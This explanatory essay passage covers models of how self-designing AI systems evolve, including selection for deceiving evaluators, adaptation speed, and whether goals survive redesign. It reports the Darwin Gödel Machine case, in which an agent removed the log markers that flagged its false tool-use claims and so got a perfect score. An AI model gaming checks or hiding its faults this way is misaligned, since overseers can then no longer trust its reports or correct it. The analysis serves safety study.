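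Average fitness may never settle under the weaker condition that each program has a probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Harris can guarantee only that long-run growth will not fall below η times the highest reachable fitness. If η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 2, that lower bound is 0.2.

Without the upper limit on fitness, a new program could be so fit that its offspring outnumber all earlier locked copies at once. If most of those offspring were failures, most of the population would be too. Even fitter programs could keep appearing and repeat the pattern, so failures might repeatedly make up a large share of the population while average fitness reached new highs.

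#### What the guarantee leaves out

In Harris's model, locked copies keep the same fitness forever. The fitness of real copies would change, though locking can preserve their abilities much more reliably. People might stop allocating resources to a copy of today's best AI once rivals improved, even if it worked as well as before. An attacker could also study an unchanging system until they found a weakness. Harris does not model rival lineages responding to one another, or programs changing how they design successors in response to the population around them.

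High fitness also helps people only if they allocate resources to the systems that benefit them. Even then, a small number of harmful systems could matter more than the average. If one system in 10,000 is dangerous and a million are running, 100 of them are dangerous. Harris shows that usefulness settles at the level expected of the fittest programs if expected usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and is never infinitely bad. He notes that this result does not cover cases where a single program could cause a catastrophe.

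### Rewarding apparent quality

People cannot directly observe how useful an AI is, so they may allocate resources to systems that only seem useful. Harris divides fitness into a part that comes from real ability and a part that comes from deceiving evaluators:

fitness = ability + deception

He assumes that the two parts vary independently and that successors inherit each separately. If fitness is also bounded and η-locking holds, both parts approach their highest reachable levels.

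For example, suppose ability can add up to 5 to a system's fitness and deception up to 2. The best honest system has a fitness of 5. A system with an ability of 4 can beat it by adding 2 for deception, but a system with the maximum of both has the highest fitness, 7. If that system and the best honest one start in equal numbers, the honest one makes up about 3 per cent of the two after ten generations. The evaluators still get the most able systems, which may make the deception harder to notice.

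Evaluators could make deception a disadvantage if they caught it often enough and cut the deceivers' resources, just as fines can make illegal shortcuts unprofitable. Harris's model includes neither this response nor AI systems that adapt to being watched. Communication among AI systems could make deception more or less common. They might share methods of fooling evaluators, which would spread deception faster than inheritance does, or they might expose one another's deception to win resources. The model shows that rewarding deception selects for it, but not how common deception would become once evaluators and AI systems both adapted.

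Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests, such as performance on a computing task, so that systems gain nothing from misleading a human judge. He accepts that they might still find ways to score well without doing what the test was meant to measure. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which researchers used markers in the agents' logs to detect when an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One descendant removed the markers and got a perfect score, so the automatic test rewarded it for hiding the fault.

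### Adaptation by selection, learning and search

Harris asks where evolution leads. In the same paper, a November 2026 draft, Lo and Zhao ask how quickly a population adapts when its environment changes, and compare three ways it could adapt.

In one model, each generation faces one of two conditions, and each individual chooses one of two actions. The action that suits the condition produces offspring and the other produces none. If the first condition occurs with probability p, the fastest-growing lineage is one in which a fraction p of individuals choose the action that suits it. A lineage whose members all chose the same action would die out the first time that action didn't suit the condition.

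A lineage that chooses the first action with some other probability f grows more slowly. Lo and Zhao call the loss growth regret:

R = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

In the main example, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that is now best, and the rest still have an f of 0.4. The majority's regret is 0.081, so the minority gains on it by about 8 per cent per generation.

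- Under Darwinian evolution, nobody's inherited behaviour changes. The population adapts only because the adapted minority spreads.
- Under Lamarckian evolution, the majority also learns. In each generation it closes 10 per cent of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
- Under agent-directed evolution, the majority first creates one or more variants of itself. Each closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a half. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before.

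Lo and Zhao simulated each process 200,000 times and counted the generations until regret had fallen to 1 per cent of its initial value.

| Process | Average number of generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 |

A rough calculation explains the differences. Regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to 1 per cent when the population's average gap falls to a tenth. Under Darwinian evolution, this happens when the adapted minority reaches 90 per cent of the population, which takes about 141 generations at a gain of 8 per cent each. A learner that closes a tenth of its gap each generation needs 22 generations, because 0.9²² is about 0.1. With a single random variant per generation, the variant closes a quarter of the gap on average and learning closes a tenth of what remains.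 This leaves 67.5 per cent of the gap after each generation, so about six generations are enough.

#### What the speeds depend on

The order of the three processes by speed follows partly from how Lo and Zhao define them. Agent-directed evolution adds search to the Lamarckian process, and every variant moves in the right direction. A real AI might spend many generations on changes that do not help. Lamarckian evolution can be slower than Darwinian evolution if learning is weak. When learners close only 1 per cent of the gap per generation, they need 223 generations. In this example, learning must close more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation to be faster than selection in the long run.

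The figures count generations, which may differ in length and in the computing they require. Ten variants require more computing than one, and even 20 variants reduce the average only to 3.7 generations, because no variant can close more than half the gap. Lo and Zhao therefore let the agent choose how many variants to create. If each variant takes a twentieth as much computing as a round of learning, an agent that minimizes the total computing needed to adapt creates five per generation. On a harder problem, where a variant can close at most a fifth of the gap, it creates only three.

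The agent controls its own evolution only through this choice. Its learning ability never improves, so the model leaves out the possibility that better systems become better at improving themselves. Harris's model allows this, because each program has its own design probabilities, but he does not estimate how fast it would happen.

#### Fast adaptation to the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that rewards the wrong behaviour. The agent then approaches the evaluator's target as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and creating more variants gets it there sooner. Its score keeps improving, but its actual growth regret never disappears.

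Suppose the best value of f is 0.6 but the evaluator aims for 0.5. An agent that starts at 0.4 and creates one variant per generation gets most of the way to 0.5 in about six generations. Individuals already at 0.6 then increase relative to the agent's lineage by only about 2 per cent per generation. If they began as one in 10,000, they need about 450 generations to become a majority. A small error by the evaluator can last longer than a large one because selection against it is weaker.

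This correction happens only because reproduction in the model depends on real results. In Harris's model, people allocate resources, and they might use the same faulty evaluation that guides the agent's search. Lineages with the right behaviour would then receive fewer resources than those with the wrong behaviour, and selection would reinforce the error. An independent check on results is therefore useful, even when it is slower than the evaluator.

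### Copying goals exactly

An AI that can design its successor could give it exactly the same goals. If every generation of AI systems did this, evolution seemingly could not change their goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, explained the reasoning in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He wrote it in response to Perry Metzger's claim that selection would continue wherever competitors with limited resources could pass on their characteristics.

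Yudkowsky replied that competition and reproduction are not enough to build complex adaptations. The selection term of the Price equation is a covariance, so it is small if members of a population hardly differ. Those differences must also last for many generations. Companies compete and sometimes create new companies, but these resemble their parents too loosely for the effects of selection to accumulate. DNA is copied with only about one error per 100 million letters in each generation, so a useful gene can spread and later genes can build on it.

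Yudkowsky's main example is a tiny machine that copies itself. Engineers could encrypt its instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. A machine with an error in its instructions would then not work, and the working machines would all have the same instructions. Errors outside the instructions might still pass from one machine to the next, but Yudkowsky expects them to make little difference to reproduction. He imagines an error that cuts the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. The faster machines would take about 3,200 years to double their numbers relative to the others. A population that doubled every 1,000 seconds would run out of material long before that, since four days of doubling would produce more machines than there are atoms in the visible universe.

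This argument shows that exact copying can stop a lineage from evolving new traits, but such copying does not stop selection among lineages that already differ. One reader of the post gave the example of a population of machines that all have a circuit to stop them from multiplying, except for one that lacks it. That machine's descendants could take over without any further change. Yudkowsky's conditions apply to the evolution of complex adaptations, and a simple difference can spread without meeting all of them.

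Lo and Zhao's Darwinian case is a numerical example of this. Every individual copies its parent's behaviour exactly, without mutation, yet selection raises the adapted lineage from one in 10,000 to about 90 per cent of the population in about 145 generations. If the behaviour were a goal, every lineage would have preserved its goal perfectly, but most of the original population's goals would still have become rare.

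#### When a goal affects fitness

Selection can favor one goal over another only if the goals affect reproduction. AI systems that were equally good at obtaining computing resources and used the same share on successors would reproduce at the same rate, whatever their goals. But some goals use resources that could have gone to successors. Unless people rewarded the help, an AI that used a tenth of its resources to help people would lose ground to one that reinvested everything, just as the slower lineage of uploads did. If each successor copied the helpful goal exactly, the lineage could not give it up to keep pace.

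If every competing AI had the same goal and copied it exactly into its successors, selection could not favor one goal over another. Starting every lineage from one design would give them all the same goal at first, just as Shulman's groups of uploads stay loyal by returning to one saved state. If there were several developers, someone would have to make them all use the same goal or control how much computing power each lineage received.

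#### Whether redesign can preserve a goal

An AI that designs a better successor has to change some parts while preserving the goal, and the changes might alter how the goal works in practice. A computer can check that two files are identical, but that check can't rule out such an alteration because an improved successor must differ from its parent. If each redesign had a 1 per cent chance of altering the goal, 37 per cent of lines would still have the original goal after 100 generations. With a chance of 1 in 10,000, the figure would be 99 per cent. A program that produced a successor every four hours would reach 100 generations in under 17 days.

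Copying an instruction word for word also does not ensure that a successor will follow it in the same way. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents all faced the same test for invented tool use, yet one removed the markers the test relied on instead of correcting the fault. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems could include principles for safe behaviour from the start, but they say it would be difficult to give a system a reason to keep them. They mention the option of including a part that the system cannot modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest. Such a part could protect a goal within one lineage, but people might still give more computing power to lineages without it.
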